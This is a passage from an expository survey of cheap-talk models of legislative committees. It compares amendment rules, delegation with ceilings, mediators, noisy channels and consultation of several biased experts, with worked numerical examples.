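Banks (1999), in *Committee proposals and restrictive rules*, studies a game in which a majority chooses the rule after the committee proposes its bill. He finds that when policy has more than one dimension, the majority almost always chooses the closed rule, and the outcome may be arbitrarily close to what the open rule would have produced. A likely reason is that the committee can write a bill that a majority slightly prefers to the result of open amendment, and that majority then votes to prevent changes.

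Banks's result removes the need for an advance promise, but it also makes closed rules weaker evidence for Gilligan and Krehbiel's explanation. A majority may restrict amendments simply to protect a bill it likes from other majorities. Showing that it did so in return for information would require evidence about what the committee knew and whether the committee would have acted differently under another rule.

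### When the status quo is far away

The floor's only protection under a closed rule is its right to keep the status quo, so it matters where the status quo is. Gilligan and Krehbiel place it at the policy an uninformed floor would choose. This simplifies the comparison and favors the floor, because an uninformed committee can't use the closed rule to move policy in its own direction.

Suppose instead that the status quo is −0.4, below the floor's ideal in every state. With a bias of 0.1, an informed committee can always propose its own ideal and expect it to pass. The floor can infer the exact state from the proposal, so it has no informational loss and loses only b², or 0.010. A bad status quo therefore improves the information the floor gets from an expert committee.

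If the committee hasn't studied the subject, though, it can still propose 0.6 and the floor will pass it, since the alternative is much worse. The floor then loses 0.093, which is 0.010 more than under an open rule with no information. The committee also has slightly less reason to learn, because it can already get its preferred outcome on average without studying. Learning saves it only the informational loss of 0.083, compared with 0.088 when the status quo is 0.5. If the effort of learning outweighs that saving, the committee won't study the subject, and the floor will have given up its right to amend without getting any information in return.

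### Expertise that works for only one policy

In Gilligan and Krehbiel's model, the committee hesitates to learn under an open rule because the floor can use the information to pursue its own goals. This fits some subjects better than others. *Policy-Specific Information and Informal Agenda Power* (Hirsch and Shotts, 2012) gives the example of a Cold War defense budget. Hawks wanted superiority over the Soviet Union and doves wanted parity, but both could work out how much to spend from the size of Soviet forces. A dovish floor that learned that size from a hawkish committee could immediately set a dovish budget.

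Other expertise is knowing how to make a particular policy work. During the 2009 health care debate, one Senate committee worked out how to design a public insurance plan. That knowledge was of little use to a senator who wanted reform without one. Another group worked out how to save money on Medicare payments, and supporters of almost any reform could use the savings.

Hirsch and Shotts replace private information with *valence*, the quality of a bill's design, which everyone values and can observe. Each bill also has a position on the ideological scale. The committee may spend resources developing a bill, but it doesn't know in advance how good the result will be. Each side's payoff is the bill's quality minus a loss that grows with the bill's distance from that side's preferred position.

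When quality is *transferable*, the results resemble Gilligan and Krehbiel's. Under an open rule, the floor moves the bill to its own preferred position and keeps the quality, so the committee gets no ideological concession. Under a closed rule, the committee can use the quality to win acceptance for a position closer to its own. Restricting amendments therefore makes the committee more willing to work on the bill's quality. The floor benefits only if the committee would not have done that work otherwise and the expected quality outweighs the ideological concession.

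When quality is *policy-specific*, the floor loses it by amending the bill's position. The committee has leverage under either rule, and it has more to gain under the open rule. An example from Hirsch and Shotts illustrates why, with the floor's ideal at 0, the status quo at 0.5 and the committee's ideal at 0.75. Losses are squared distances, and quality follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 1.

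Under the open rule, the floor will adopt its own ideal of 0 unless the committee offers something better. The committee works on a bill at about 0.45. If it passes, the move from 0 to 0.45 is worth 0.47 to the committee, not counting the bill's quality. Under the closed rule, the committee can already count on a policy of at least 0.5. It works on a bill at about 0.63, and moving there from the status quo is worth only 0.05. The following limits come from applying Hirsch and Shotts's formulas to this example.

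| Kind of expertise | Highest cost the committee will pay, open rule | Highest cost, closed rule |
|---|---|---|
| Transferable | 1.00 | 1.06 |
| Policy-specific | 1.37 | 1.03 |

A closed rule thus gives the committee some of what it would otherwise have to earn by producing a good bill. Hirsch and Shotts prove that with policy-specific quality, the floor never benefits from choosing the closed rule. The open rule leads to more effort and more moderate policies, and the floor can always choose its own ideal policy if the bill turns out badly. This conclusion also doesn't depend on the floor keeping a promise, because the floor makes no promise under the open rule.

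Policy-specific quality also changes the advice about appointing committees. In Gilligan and Krehbiel's model, the floor benefits from a committee that shares its views. When quality is policy-specific, such a committee may not care enough about changing policy to do demanding work. In Hirsch and Shotts's example, a committee with the same ideal as the floor will put in at most 1 unit of effort. If the work takes 1.2 units, the floor does better to appoint a committee whose ideal is 0.75, and if it takes 1.5, the floor needs one whose ideal is 1.5. The floor should pick the least extreme committee that is willing to do the work.

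The result for policy-specific quality doesn't require a sharp division between the two kinds of expertise. It still holds if some quality carries over to other positions, as long as it falls off quickly enough. It also holds if the committee can move the quality to another position but the floor can't, such as when the expertise lies in drafting laws that will survive a court challenge.

Hirsch and Shotts show that a closed rule's effect on a committee's effort depends on whether the floor could take the committee's work and use it for something else. They predict that committees will work under restrictive rules more often when their expertise is transferable in this way. Because everyone in their model can see how good a bill is, the model leaves out the problem of credible advice, and the result doesn't show that a closed rule fails to draw out hidden facts.

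## Delegating the decision or talking through an intermediary

Under a closed rule, the deciding body gives up the right to amend a proposal but can still reject it. It can give up more power by letting the expert decide, or keep all its power and change how the advice reaches it. At a bias of 0.1, the body loses 0.031 under direct talk and 0.015 under Gilligan and Krehbiel's closed rule, and these are the losses the two alternatives need to improve on.

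### Handing over the decision

An expert who decides alone chooses its own ideal, θ + b, in every state and loses nothing. The outcome is always b away from the body's ideal, so the body loses b², which is 0.010 at a bias of 0.1. *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein 2000) treats delegation as an alternative to communication, in which a principal gives up control so that the organization makes better use of what its members know.

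In the uniform case, delegation is better for the body than direct talk whenever informative talk is possible. With N intervals, the body's loss from direct talk is 1/(12N²) + b²(N² − 1)/3. When N is 2 or more, the second term alone is at least b², the loss from delegation. Delegation's relative advantage is greatest for small biases, because the loss from talk shrinks roughly in proportion to the bias, while the loss from delegation shrinks with its square. At a bias of 0.01, the loss from talk is about 33 times the loss from delegation.

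Once the bias b reaches 1/4, talk conveys nothing and the body's loss is 1/12. Delegation gives a loss of b², which stays below 1/12 until the bias reaches about 0.289. Between 0.25 and 0.289, the body should therefore let the expert decide, even though it would learn nothing from the expert's advice. With a larger bias, it should decide without advice.

These limits depend on how much the body doesn't know. If it already knew that the state lay between 0.4 and 0.6, it would lose only 0.003 by deciding for itself, less than the 0.010 it would lose by delegating to an expert with a bias of 0.1. Delegating also helps only if the expert is informed, because an expert with the same bias who knows nothing would still move the decision from 0.5 to 0.6.

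Delegation also loses its advantage when the decision has only two possible levels. If the body can choose only 0.25 or 0.75, an expert with a bias of 0.1 recommends 0.75 whenever the state is above 0.4. The body's best choice is to follow that advice, so the result is the same whether the body or the expert decides.

As under a closed rule, the body must not overrule the expert afterwards. An expert who expects to be overruled will exaggerate, and the loss returns to 0.031, the same as from direct talk. Suppose similar decisions keep coming and overruling the expert once would destroy the expert's trust for good. The body then does better to keep its word as long as each decision carries at least b² ÷ (loss from direct talk) as much weight as the one before, which is 32 per cent at a bias of 0.1 and 66 per cent at 0.2.

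Delegating some decisions can change how informative the agent's advice is about the rest. In Alonso (2009), a principal can commit in advance only to who makes which decisions, and hears cheap talk from the agent about the decisions the principal keeps. If two activities are complements, so that more of one makes more of the other worthwhile, sharing control with the agent can always make its advice more informative, but if they are substitutes, sharing control makes the advice worse.

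### A ceiling on the expert's choice

An expert with an upward bias never chooses too low a number, so the only useful limit is an upper one. Under a ceiling c, the expert gets θ + b as long as that is below c and otherwise chooses c. The body's expected loss is

b²(c − b) + [b³ + (1 − c)³]/3

The first term covers the states in which the expert gets its way and the second covers the states in which the ceiling binds. Setting the derivative with respect to c equal to zero gives b² = (1 − c)², so the best ceiling is 1 − b, and the loss is

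b² − 4b³/3

With a bias of 0.1, the ceiling is 0.9 and the loss is about 0.0087. The expert chooses 0.9 in every state above 0.8. Those states also average 0.9, so the body gets what it would have chosen if it knew only that the state was above 0.8.

A ceiling matters more when the bias is larger. At a bias of 0.3, the body loses 0.090 under full delegation, 0.083 without advice, and only 0.054 if it delegates with a ceiling of 0.7. Delegating stops helping at a bias of 1/2, where the ceiling falls to 0.5 and the expert chooses 0.5 in every state.

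Nahum Melumad and Toshiyuki Shibano showed in 1991 that this ceiling is the best rule that doesn't involve chance. *Mediation, arbitration and negotiation* (Goltsman, Hörner and colleagues, 2009) proves that it remains the best even if a neutral arbitrator, whose decisions bind both sides, may decide partly at random. Bengt Holmström, and later Ricardo Alonso and Niko Matouschek, studied limits on discretion more generally.

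In their argument, the gain from lowering decisions is smaller than the loss from the risk this adds. Suppose the arbitrator wants to lower the average decision by 0.01 in states below 0.4. Experts in those states would respond by overstating slightly, so the arbitrator has to make decisions less predictable as reports rise. The added risk must continue above 0.4, because otherwise an expert at 0.4 would claim to have seen a slightly higher state. At a bias of 0.1, the lower decisions reduce the body's loss by less than 0.001, while the added risk increases it by at least 0.006.

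Tymofiy Mylovanov showed that a veto can have the same effect as a ceiling if the body can choose the status quo in advance, a result that *Legislative Committees as Information Intermediaries* (Ambrus, Azevedo and colleagues, 2013) applies to legislatures. In the running case, the right status quo is 0.9. The floor passes a bill of 0.3 because it infers that the state is 0.2, so 0.9 would be far too high. It rejects any bill above 0.9 because only experts who see a state above 0.8 would want one, and those states average 0.9. Ambrus and colleagues think this is rarely practical, because the legislature would first have to pass a separate bill, written by an unbiased committee, to move the status quo.

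With a ceiling, the body has to resist both lowering the expert's choices and granting exceptions. It would like to lower any choice below 0.9 by 0.1, as under full delegation. Some requests for exceptions will be reasonable, since both sides would prefer 0.98 to 0.9 if the state is 0.98. But if the body grants exceptions to experts who merely say that the state is very high, any expert can exceed the ceiling by saying so.

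### How noise lets the expert say more

If the body can't bind itself, it can still improve on direct talk by making the channel less reliable. Blume, Board and Kawamura (2007), in *Noisy talk*, trace the idea to an example by Roger Myerson in which a carrier pigeon arrives only half the time. The expert sends the pigeon in only one of two states. If it arrives, the listener knows the state, and if it doesn't, the listener can't tell whether it got lost or was never sent. Communication works here but would fail with a reliable messenger.

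Blume and colleagues also work out a case with a bias of 0.1. In an equivalent version with letters, one letter in 126 goes missing, and the expert behaves as follows:

- in states below 0.04, it sends nothing
- between 0.04 and 0.32, it writes "middle", and the body chooses 0.18 if the letter arrives
- above 0.32, it writes "high", and the body chooses 0.66 if the letter arrives

If every letter arrived, silence would mean a state below 0.04, and the body would choose 0.02. An expert who saw 0.03 would want 0.13, so it would write "middle" instead, and the scheme would fail. When letters sometimes go missing, silence leaves a 16 per cent chance that the state is higher and the letter was lost, so the body chooses 0.10. That is close enough to 0.13 for the expert to stay silent. The expert is willing to reveal a low state because the body, unsure what silence means, chooses something closer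 to what the expert wants.

The body's loss falls from 0.0308 to 0.0300. The finer division of states would by itself reduce the loss to 0.0280, but the missing letters add about 0.0004, and not knowing whether a letter went missing adds 0.0015. No other level of noise gives a lower loss at this bias.

For biases between 1/4 and 1/2, where direct talk conveys no information, any amount of noise allows some communication that benefits both sides. For smaller biases, a little noise helps except at 1/8, 1/18, 1/32 and so on, where direct talk already does as well as any noisy channel could.

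### A neutral mediator

A mediator can add the noise deliberately. It hears the expert in private and recommends an action, which the body is free to ignore. The best mediator always adds some randomness. Goltsman and colleagues point out that a mediator that only relayed or censored messages would be useless, since the expert could do the same alone.

They also prove that no mediator can reduce the body's loss below b(1 − b)/3, which is 0.030 at a bias of 0.1. Write D for the body's expected loss and ℓ₀ for the loss of an expert who sees the lowest state. Since the body is free to choose, the expert's expected loss is again D + b². The expert must also have no reason to misreport, and in the uniform case this makes the same expected loss equal to ℓ₀ + b − 2D. Setting the two equal gives

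D = [b(1 − b) + ℓ₀]/3

This formula covers every equilibrium in which the body makes the final decision and the expert is free to misreport. An expert who sees state 0 wants 0.10 but gets 0.15 under direct talk, so ℓ₀ is 0.0025 and the body loses 0.0308. With the missing letters, that expert gets 0.10, so ℓ₀ is zero and the body's loss falls to 0.030, the minimum under the formula. Unless something forces the expert to report truthfully, the body can lose less than that only by giving up the final decision.

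The deciding body has no reason to overrule a mediator, because the recommendation is already the body's best choice given what it knows. Wolitzky describes mediated communication as one side committing in advance to the design of a noisy channel, with the expert then choosing what to put into it. But the body must not learn what the expert originally said. If it can read the mediator's notes or ask the expert what was in the missing letter, the channel is no longer noisy and the benefit of mediation is lost.

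### A conversation in two rounds

*The art of conversation* (Krishna and Morgan, 2004) shows that an expert and a decision-maker can also improve on a single message without a third party by talking more than once, provided the conversation includes an element of chance that neither side controls.

For a bias of 0.1, solving the conditions that Goltsman and colleagues give for this scheme produces the following conversation. The expert says whether the state is above or below 0.2. At the same moment, each side names a whole number from 1 to 9. They add the two numbers, subtracting 9 if the total is above 9, and the conversation ends if the result is 4 or less. As long as one side picks at random, the chance that the conversation ends here is 4/9, whatever the other side does.

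If the expert said "below", the body chooses 0.1. If the expert said "above" and the conversation ends, the body chooses 0.6. If the conversation continues after "above", the expert also says whether the state is above or below 0.4, and the body chooses 0.7 if it is above and 0.3 if it is below.

An expert who sees 0.2 wants 0.3. Saying "below" gives it 0.1, for a loss of 0.04. Saying "above" gives it 0.3 with probability 5/9 and 0.6 otherwise, for an average loss that is also 0.04. The expert is therefore indifferent between the two, and experts who see lower states prefer to say "below". Without the lottery, the same expert would always say "above" and get 0.3. The scheme relies on the expert disliking the risk of a cut-off conversation, which keeps "above" from being too attractive.

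The body's expected loss is 0.030, the same as with the best mediator. Goltsman and colleagues prove that two rounds are as good as a mediator for any bias up to 1/8. For biases between 1/8 and 1/2, no fixed number of rounds can match the mediator. To match it, every expert who sees a state below 2b would have to accept an action of b. But an expert who sees a state just below 2b wants almost 3b, and once the bias exceeds 1/8, it would rather claim to have seen a higher state. Conversation can still help somewhat above 1/8, but nobody has found an informative one for biases above about 0.354. It is not known whether a conversation with no set limit on its length could match the mediator.

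The body doesn't need to make a formal promise, since it acts on its own best judgment throughout. But both sides have to stop talking when the lottery result requires it. At that point the body knows only that the state is above 0.2, and on average both would gain from one more question. If they always kept talking, the lottery would carry no risk, and an expert who saw a state slightly below 0.2 would no longer admit it.

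### Sending a biased committee to ask

In Gilligan and Krehbiel's model, the committee learns the facts through its own research. Ambrus and colleagues assume instead that the committee knows only what it hears from a lobbyist with its own bias, so the lobbyist is the expert and the committee is an intermediary. In their model, the legislature chooses both the committee's leaning and the amendment rule. The status quo is so bad that the legislature passes any bill under a closed rule, so a closed rule amounts to full delegation to the committee.

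When the lobbyist's bias, b, is 0.1, the legislature does best with a closed rule and a committee that shares the lobbyist's views exactly. The lobbyist tells such a committee everything, and the floor loses 0.010, the same as if the lobbyist wrote the law. Moving the committee's views a small distance d toward the floor's would reduce the loss from bias by about 2bd but increase the loss from missing information by about d/3, so it helps only when b exceeds 1/6.

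Dessein found a role for intermediaries who limit the loss of control while preserving enough communication. When the lobbyist's bias is between 1/6 and about 0.32, the best committee for the floor leans partway toward the lobbyist. At a bias of 0.2, that committee leans by about 0.145, and the floor loses 0.038, compared with 0.040 if it delegates to the lobbyist. A ceiling on the lobbyist's choice would reduce the loss to 0.029, so an intermediary is mainly useful to a body that can choose who decides but can't enforce a limit on the decision.

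For lobbyist biases between about 0.32 and 1/2, the best arrangement is an open rule and a committee biased against the lobbyist. Ambrus and colleagues illustrate this with a lobbyist bias of 0.3 and a committee bias of −0.133. The lobbyist privately tells the committee whether the state is above or below 0.133. If the lobbyist says "low", the committee reports "low" to the floor. If the lobbyist says "high", the committee reports "high" about 87 per cent of the time and "low" otherwise. The floor chooses 0.30 after a "low" report and 0.567 after a "high" report.

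A committee that has heard "high" wants 0.433, halfway between the two actions, so it is willing to report either. A lobbyist who sees 0.133 also wants 0.433 and is willing to tell the truth. As with the missing letters, "low" leads to a fairly high action because it is sometimes reported when the state is high. The floor loses 0.070, compared with 0.083 if it questioned the lobbyist directly.

Ambrus and colleagues argue that a committee need not literally choose its report by chance. If the floor is slightly unsure of the committee's leaning, the committee can have a definite preference in each case and still look unpredictable to the floor. Their real-world example is a fiscally conservative budget committee that hears from interest groups who want more money. *Transfer of Authority within Bureaucracy* describes a similar effect, in which a minister can gain by hearing from a junior official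 through a senior one with the opposite bias.

If the floor can still amend, a committee that shares the lobbyist's views doesn't help, because it will repeat what the lobbyist would have said. At a bias of 0.1, the loss returns to 0.031. An opposed committee under an open rule requires no promise from the floor, but the lobbyist has to speak to the committee in private, because the committee's distortions would have no effect if the floor could listen in.

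Legislatures with standing committees can't choose a committee's bias afresh for each bill. When that bias is fixed, Ambrus and colleagues find that a closed rule never benefits the legislature if the committee is biased in the opposite direction from the lobbyist, or if the committee's bias is above 0.289.

### The procedures at a bias of 0.1

| Procedure | Deciding body's loss | Expert's loss | What it requires |
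|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 0.0833 | 0.0933 | nothing |
| Direct talk | 0.0308 | 0.0408 | nothing |
| Best noisy channel or mediator | 0.0300 | 0.0400 | the body never learns the original message |
| Two rounds of talk | 0.0300 | 0.0400 | both sides stop when the lottery says so |
| Best opposed committee, open rule | 0.0300 | 0.0400 | the expert speaks to the committee in private |
| Closed rule, status quo at 0.5 | 0.0153 | 0.0053 | the body doesn't amend |
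| Full delegation, directly or through an aligned committee | 0.0100 | 0 | the body doesn't overrule |
| Delegation with a ceiling of 0.9 | 0.0087 | 0.0027 | the body doesn't overrule or grant exceptions |
| Expert bound to tell the truth | 0 | 0.0100 | the expert keeps a promise made before learning the state |

At this bias, the best procedures that leave the body free to choose and the expert free to lie improve on direct talk by less than 3 per cent, while full delegation cuts the loss by two-thirds. The ceiling lowers the body's loss by a further 0.0013 but raises the expert's by 0.0027, so an expert who could pay the body to remove the ceiling would do so.

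## Consulting several experts with different biases

A body that keeps the final decision loses at least 0.030 when it relies on cheap talk from one expert whose bias is 0.1. A second expert who knows the same facts can remove this limit, because the body can compare the two accounts. In some models the body then learns everything the experts know, even when neither would tell the whole truth if consulted alone.

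### Two experts who lean the same way

Suppose two experts know the state and both want a higher action than the body does, one by 0.1 and the other by 0.2. They report at the same time, and the body acts on the lower report. If the state is 0.3 and one expert says so, the other gains nothing by reporting 0.4, because the body ignores the higher report. Reporting less than 0.3 would lower the action, which neither expert wants. Both therefore tell the truth, and the body loses nothing, compared with 0.031 if it hears only the less biased expert. This works however large the biases are.

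Both experts would do better by inflating their reports together. If they both report 0.4, the body chooses 0.4, which is ideal for the less biased expert and an improvement for the other. Battaglini (1999) points out in *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk* that neither has anything to lose from this agreement. It needs no enforcement, because an expert who went back to reporting 0.3 would only lower the action. Any shared exaggeration up to the smaller of the two biases is stable for the same reason. The experts may not even have to meet, because an expert who inflates alone loses nothing under this rule and can wait for the other to notice.

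Honest mistakes cause a different problem, because they let an expert lie without being detected. Suppose each expert independently misreads the state one time in twenty and sees a random figure instead. A committee that expects honesty and hears 0.3 and 0.5 knows that at least one expert is wrong, but it can't tell which, so its best choice is about 0.4. An expert who sees 0.3 and wants 0.4 can therefore report 0.5 and get it. Battaglini proves that when the state is a single number, fully honest reporting can't be an equilibrium if experts make errors of this kind, however rare the errors are and whichever way the experts are biased.

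### Two experts who lean in opposite directions

Now suppose the agriculture committee has two members who know the state. The farm member wants the subsidy to be 0.1 higher than the floor does, and the budget member wants it 0.1 lower. Acting on the lower report would let the budget member decide the subsidy, so the floor needs another way to respond when the reports differ.

Gilligan and Krehbiel proposed one equilibrium in 1989, and Krishna and Morgan proposed another in 2001. *The Informational Theory of Legislative Committees* (Battaglini, Lai and colleagues, 2017) describes both for a state uniformly distributed between 0 and 1.

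In Gilligan and Krehbiel's equilibrium under an open rule, the floor follows the two reports if they match. If they don't, it treats both as worthless and chooses 0.5, as it would without advice. This threat is effective only when the state is far from 0.5:

- If the state is 0.25, the farm member wants 0.35. The truth leads to 0.25, which is 0.10 away, and a disagreement leads to 0.5, which is 0.15 away. The farm member tells the truth.
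- If the state is 0.35, the farm member wants 0.45. A disagreement now leads to an action only 0.05 away, so the farm member would rather contradict the budget member.

The budget member has the same temptation in states somewhat above 0.5. The floor therefore learns the exact state if it is below 0.3 or above 0.7. Otherwise it learns only that the state is between those values, and chooses 0.5. Its expected loss is (4b)³/12, or 0.0053. The informational loss is the same in the closed-rule equilibrium with a single committee, but there the floor also bears a distributional loss of 0.010.

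Under the closed rule, with the status quo again at 0.5, the farm member proposes the bill and the budget member comments on it. The comment helps most when the state is between 0.6 and 0.8. With a single committee, the floor had to accept a bill of 0.9 throughout that range. Here the farm member has to propose something that the budget member likes at least as much as the status quo. If the state is 0.7, for example, the budget member wants 0.6, so the farm member can ask for no more than 0.7, which is what the floor wants. The floor's loss is 0.0073, about half its loss with one committee.

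In this equilibrium, the closed rule reduces the floor's informational loss but increases its distributional loss. At a bias of 0.1, the informational loss is 0.0037 instead of 0.0053, but the farm member still gets its ideal policy in most states, which adds a distributional loss of 0.0036. The two rules are equally good for the floor at a bias of 1/8, and the closed rule is better at larger biases, up to 1/4. Gilligan and Krehbiel's argument for restricting amendments is thus strongest when the two opposed members are far apart, whereas with a single committee it was strongest when the committee was moderate.

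### An action that rewards neither liar

Krishna and Morgan reversed the ranking of the rules by showing that, when members have opposed biases, full efficiency is possible under the open rule but never under the closed rule. They get this result by letting the floor's response to two conflicting reports depend on the content of both.

Suppose the farm member reports 0.6 and the budget member reports 0.5. The floor can't tell who lied, so it needs an action that neither would have lied to get. One such action is 0.7:

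- If the state is 0.5, the farm member lied. It wants 0.6, and 0.7 is no closer to that than the 0.5 it would have got by telling the truth.
- If the state is 0.6, the budget member lied. It wants 0.5, and 0.7 is further from that than the 0.6 it would have got by telling the truth.

Each report rules out a range of actions of length 2b. The budget member's report of 0.5 rules out actions between 0.5 and 0.7, because the farm member would gain from any of them if the state were 0.5. The farm member's report of 0.6 rules out actions between 0.4 and 0.6. Some action is always left over if the two ranges can't cover the whole scale, which requires a bias of no more than 1/4. For unequal biases, Battaglini finds that full revelation is possible exactly when the two biases sum to no more than half the length of the scale.

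Under the closed rule, the floor can't make the necessary threats because it can only pass the bill or keep the status quo. If the state is 0.55, the floor wants a bill of 0.55, but the budget member wants 0.45 and prefers the status quo of 0.5. The budget member will therefore object to an honest bill if the floor gives in to objections, but if the floor ignores them, the farm member has no reason to propose an honest bill. Krishna and Morgan also consider a modified rule, under which both members propose bills and the floor chooses one of them or the status quo. Full efficiency is possible under this rule too.

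| Floor's expected loss | Open rule, bias 0.1 | Closed rule, bias 0.1 | Open rule, bias 0.2 | Closed rule, bias 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gilligan and Krehbiel's equilibrium | 0.0053 | 0.0073 | 0.0427 | 0.0187 |
| Krishna and Morgan's equilibrium | 0 | 0.0013 | 0 | 0.0107 |

Krehbiel replied in 2001 that signaling seemed much less plausible in Krishna and Morgan's main result than in the earlier models, and that their result fits the evidence on the choice of rules less well. Studies had found that restrictive rules are more common for committees whose members disagree more, which is consistent with the 1989 model. If opposed members reveal everything under an open rule, the floor has no informational reason to restrict amendments on their bills.

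The signaling in the example above looks odd because the floor hears 0.5 and 0.6 and acts as though the state were 0.7, which is higher than even the farm member claimed. The definition of equilibrium permits this because the two reports always match in equilibrium, so the rules of probability don't limit what the floor believes after a mismatch. A real floor would more likely choose something around 0.55, and both members would expect it to. Gilligan and Krehbiel's equilibrium has a similar problem, since a floor that hears 0.20 and 0.21 ignores both and chooses 0.5. But that reaction is simple, and people in the experiment by Battaglini and colleagues often showed it. Krishna and Morgan's result is better read as showing what is possible under the open rule than as predicting how legislators will behave.

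### What survives small errors

Lu (2017), in *Coordination-Free Equilibria in Cheap Talk Games*, examines which equilibria remain when experts see the state with slight errors and may disagree about what those errors look like. In these equilibria, the experts' messages together reveal only an interval containing the state, as a single expert's message would. Only one expert changes its message at each boundary between intervals, so the experts never have to switch at exactly the same point.

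In one such equilibrium, the floor asks the farm member whether the state is below 0.2 and the budget member whether it is above 0.8. It chooses 0.1 if the farm member says yes, 0.9 if the budget member says yes, and 0.5 if both say no. Each member is asked only the question on which a yes moves the choice against its bias. A farm member who sees 0.2 wants 0.3, which is halfway between 0.1 and 0.5, so it is indifferent at the cutoff and answers truthfully on either side of it. The floor's loss is 0.019, compared with 0.031 with one expert.

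Finer divisions are possible at this bias, but Lu proves that even with a great many experts, equilibria of this kind can't approach full revelation as long as every expert's bias stays above some minimum. In the uniform case, adding an expert who leans the same way as the first and is at least as biased provides no benefit. When the scale is long relative to the biases, the best pair is the least biased expert on each side, and consulting more experts typically brings only a modest gain.

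### Hearing experts in turn

Experts often know what their colleagues have already said. *A Model of Expertise* (Krishna and Morgan, 1999) studies a decision-maker who hears two experts in public, one after the other.

If both experts lean upward and speak in turn, they can exaggerate together without a secret agreement. Suppose the state is 0.3 and the body still acts on the lower report. The first expert says 0.4. The second, having heard this, can lower the action but not raise it, so it also says 0.4. The first can predict this, so it can exaggerate safely. Krishna and Morgan find that the body never gains by adding a more biased expert who leans the same way. With biases of 0.1 and 0.2, its loss stays at 0.031. Before learning the state, even the more biased expert would agree that the body should consult only the less biased one.

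Opposed experts can check each other, but a rule that deters small exaggerations may not deter large ones. Suppose the farm member speaks first, and the floor adopts its figure unless the budget member objects, in which case the floor chooses 0.2 less than that figure. If the state is 0.3 and the farm member says 0.4, the budget member objects and the floor chooses 0.2, as the budget member wants. The farm member would have done better by telling the truth. But if the farm member says 0.6, the objection lowers the action to 0.4, which is what the farm member wanted.

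Krishna and Morgan prove that no other response by the body would make the experts reveal everything. Consulting two opposed experts is still better than consulting one, and it can make them reveal the exact state over part of the scale even if neither would reveal anything useful alone. The benefit disappears if both are extremists, or if an extremist speaks last. The published version, *A model of expertise* (2001), adds that a longer debate with a chance for rebuttal may lead opposed experts to reveal everything.

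When two experts lean the same way, a body that can choose how to consult them should therefore ask them separately, before either hears the other's advice.

### Decisions with more than one part

The results so far depend heavily on what the body does when experts disagree. Battaglini found that when a decision has at least two parts, the body can avoid this problem by asking each expert a different question, so their answers can't conflict.

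Suppose a chamber must set a farm subsidy and a road budget. With full information, it would choose 0.3 for the subsidy and 0.6 for roads. A farm committee and a transport committee both know these figures. The farm committee wants the subsidy to be 0.2 higher but agrees with the chamber about roads. The transport committee wants 0.2 more for roads but agrees with the chamber about the subsidy. The chamber asks the farm committee only about roads and the transport committee only about the subsidy.

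The farm committee would like a subsidy of 0.5, but the transport committee's answer fixes it at 0.3. The farm committee can influence only the road budget, where it wants 0.6 just as the chamber does, so it says 0.6. The transport committee is honest for the same reason. The argument holds for biases of any size, so a farm committee that wanted ten times the subsidy would give the same answer about roads. The published version of Battaglini's paper (2002) concludes that with several experts and more than one dimension, full revelation is generically possible even when the conflict of interest is arbitrarily large.

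The committees needn't be unbiased on either subject. Suppose the farm committee wants 0.2 more for the subsidy and 0.1 more for roads, while the transport committee wants 0.1 more for the subsidy and 0.2 more for roads. The chamber can then ask about combinations of the two figures:

- It asks the transport committee for twice the right subsidy plus the right road budget. The honest answer is 2 × 0.3 + 0.6 = 1.2.
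- It asks the farm committee for the right subsidy plus twice the right road budget. The honest answer is 0.3 + 2 × 0.6 = 1.5.

From these answers the chamber can calculate a subsidy of 0.3 and a road budget of 0.6. If the farm committee says 1.8 instead of 1.5, the chamber calculates a subsidy of 0.2 and a road budget of 0.8, which raises the farm committee's loss from 0.05 to 0.10. Any false answer from the committee moves the outcome at right angles to the direction of its bias, and so further from what it wants.

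This method fails if the two biases point in exactly the same or opposite directions, because the two questions are then the same. In Battaglini's model any other pair of directions works, however close together, but in practice directions that nearly coincide would magnify errors in the answers. If the transport committee's bias were 0.2 for the subsidy and 0.11 for roads, the chamber would be asking for 2θ₁ + θ₂ and 2θ₁ + 1.1θ₂, where θ₁ is the right subsidy and θ₂ the right road budget. It could find θ₂ only from the small difference between the answers, so an error of 0.01 in one of them would put the road budget off by 0.1.

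Battaglini motivates his model with the 1977 debate over the Clean Air Act. He quotes David Austen-Smith's account, in which supporters of stricter rules talked about health and the environment and almost ignored the economy, while opponents talked mainly about jobs. Each side specialized, as in the model, but each seems to have picked the topic that helped its case, whereas Battaglini's method requires the deciding body to pick the question.

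### When the parts can't vary freely

Battaglini's method works without threats only if every pair of answers describes a possible state. *Multi-sender cheap talk with restricted state spaces* (Ambrus and Takahashi, 2008) gives an example where some pairs don't. A policymaker divides a fixed budget among education, the military and healthcare. A left-wing analyst wants more for education, a right-wing analyst wants more for the military, and neither is biased about healthcare. Following Battaglini, the policymaker takes the education figure from the right-wing analyst and the military figure from the left-wing one, and gives the rest to healthcare.

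Suppose the answers are 50 per cent for education and 60 per cent for the military. They can't both be true, so the policymaker again needs a response to contradictions. Spending the whole budget on healthcare works because it gives neither analyst anything they care about, so neither will provoke it, however biased they are. Ambrus and Takahashi show that for very large biases, full revelation depends on whether the range of possible states contains a point like this, which is as bad as possible for both experts. If each analyst instead wanted to take money from the other's item, the worst outcome for one would be the best for the other, and full revelation would fail once the biases were large enough.

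Even if such a point exists, it may be a poor guide to behavior. Answers that add up to 101 per cent probably reflect a small mistake, and few policymakers would respond by abolishing the education and military budgets. When Ambrus and Takahashi rule out drastic reactions to reports that nearly agree, full revelation becomes much rarer. If the range of possible states is two-dimensional and has a smooth edge, full revelation is impossible with any two experts who don't lean in exactly the same direction, however slight their biases are. Some information usually still gets through. Under mild conditions, the amount doesn't shrink to zero even as the biases grow without limit, unless the experts are directly opposed.

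### When one answer gives away another

A single expert can't do what Battaglini's two experts do, even on a dimension where it has no bias. *On the Limits of Communication in Multidimensional Cheap Talk* (Levy and Razin, 2007) explains that this is because information about one dimension often reveals something about another.

For example, floods increase the need for both farm subsidies and road repairs. Suppose that whenever the chamber raises its estimate for roads by 0.1, it also raises its estimate of the right subsidy by 0.05. If it asks only the farm committee, and only about roads, the committee has a reason to exaggerate after all. If the committee has a bias of 0.2 on the subsidy and an honest answer would lead the chamber to the right subsidy, the committee does best to overstate the road figure by 0.08. The chamber will expect this and stop trusting the committee's answers about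 roads.

In the earlier working paper *Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, Levy and Razin prove that when the conflict with a single expert is large enough, informative equilibria exist only by coincidence. A slight change in the odds of different states, the weight each side puts on the two subjects, or the direction of the bias would eliminate them. The result also applies to the comparative claims Chakraborty and Harbaugh studied, at least for payoffs like the squared losses used here.

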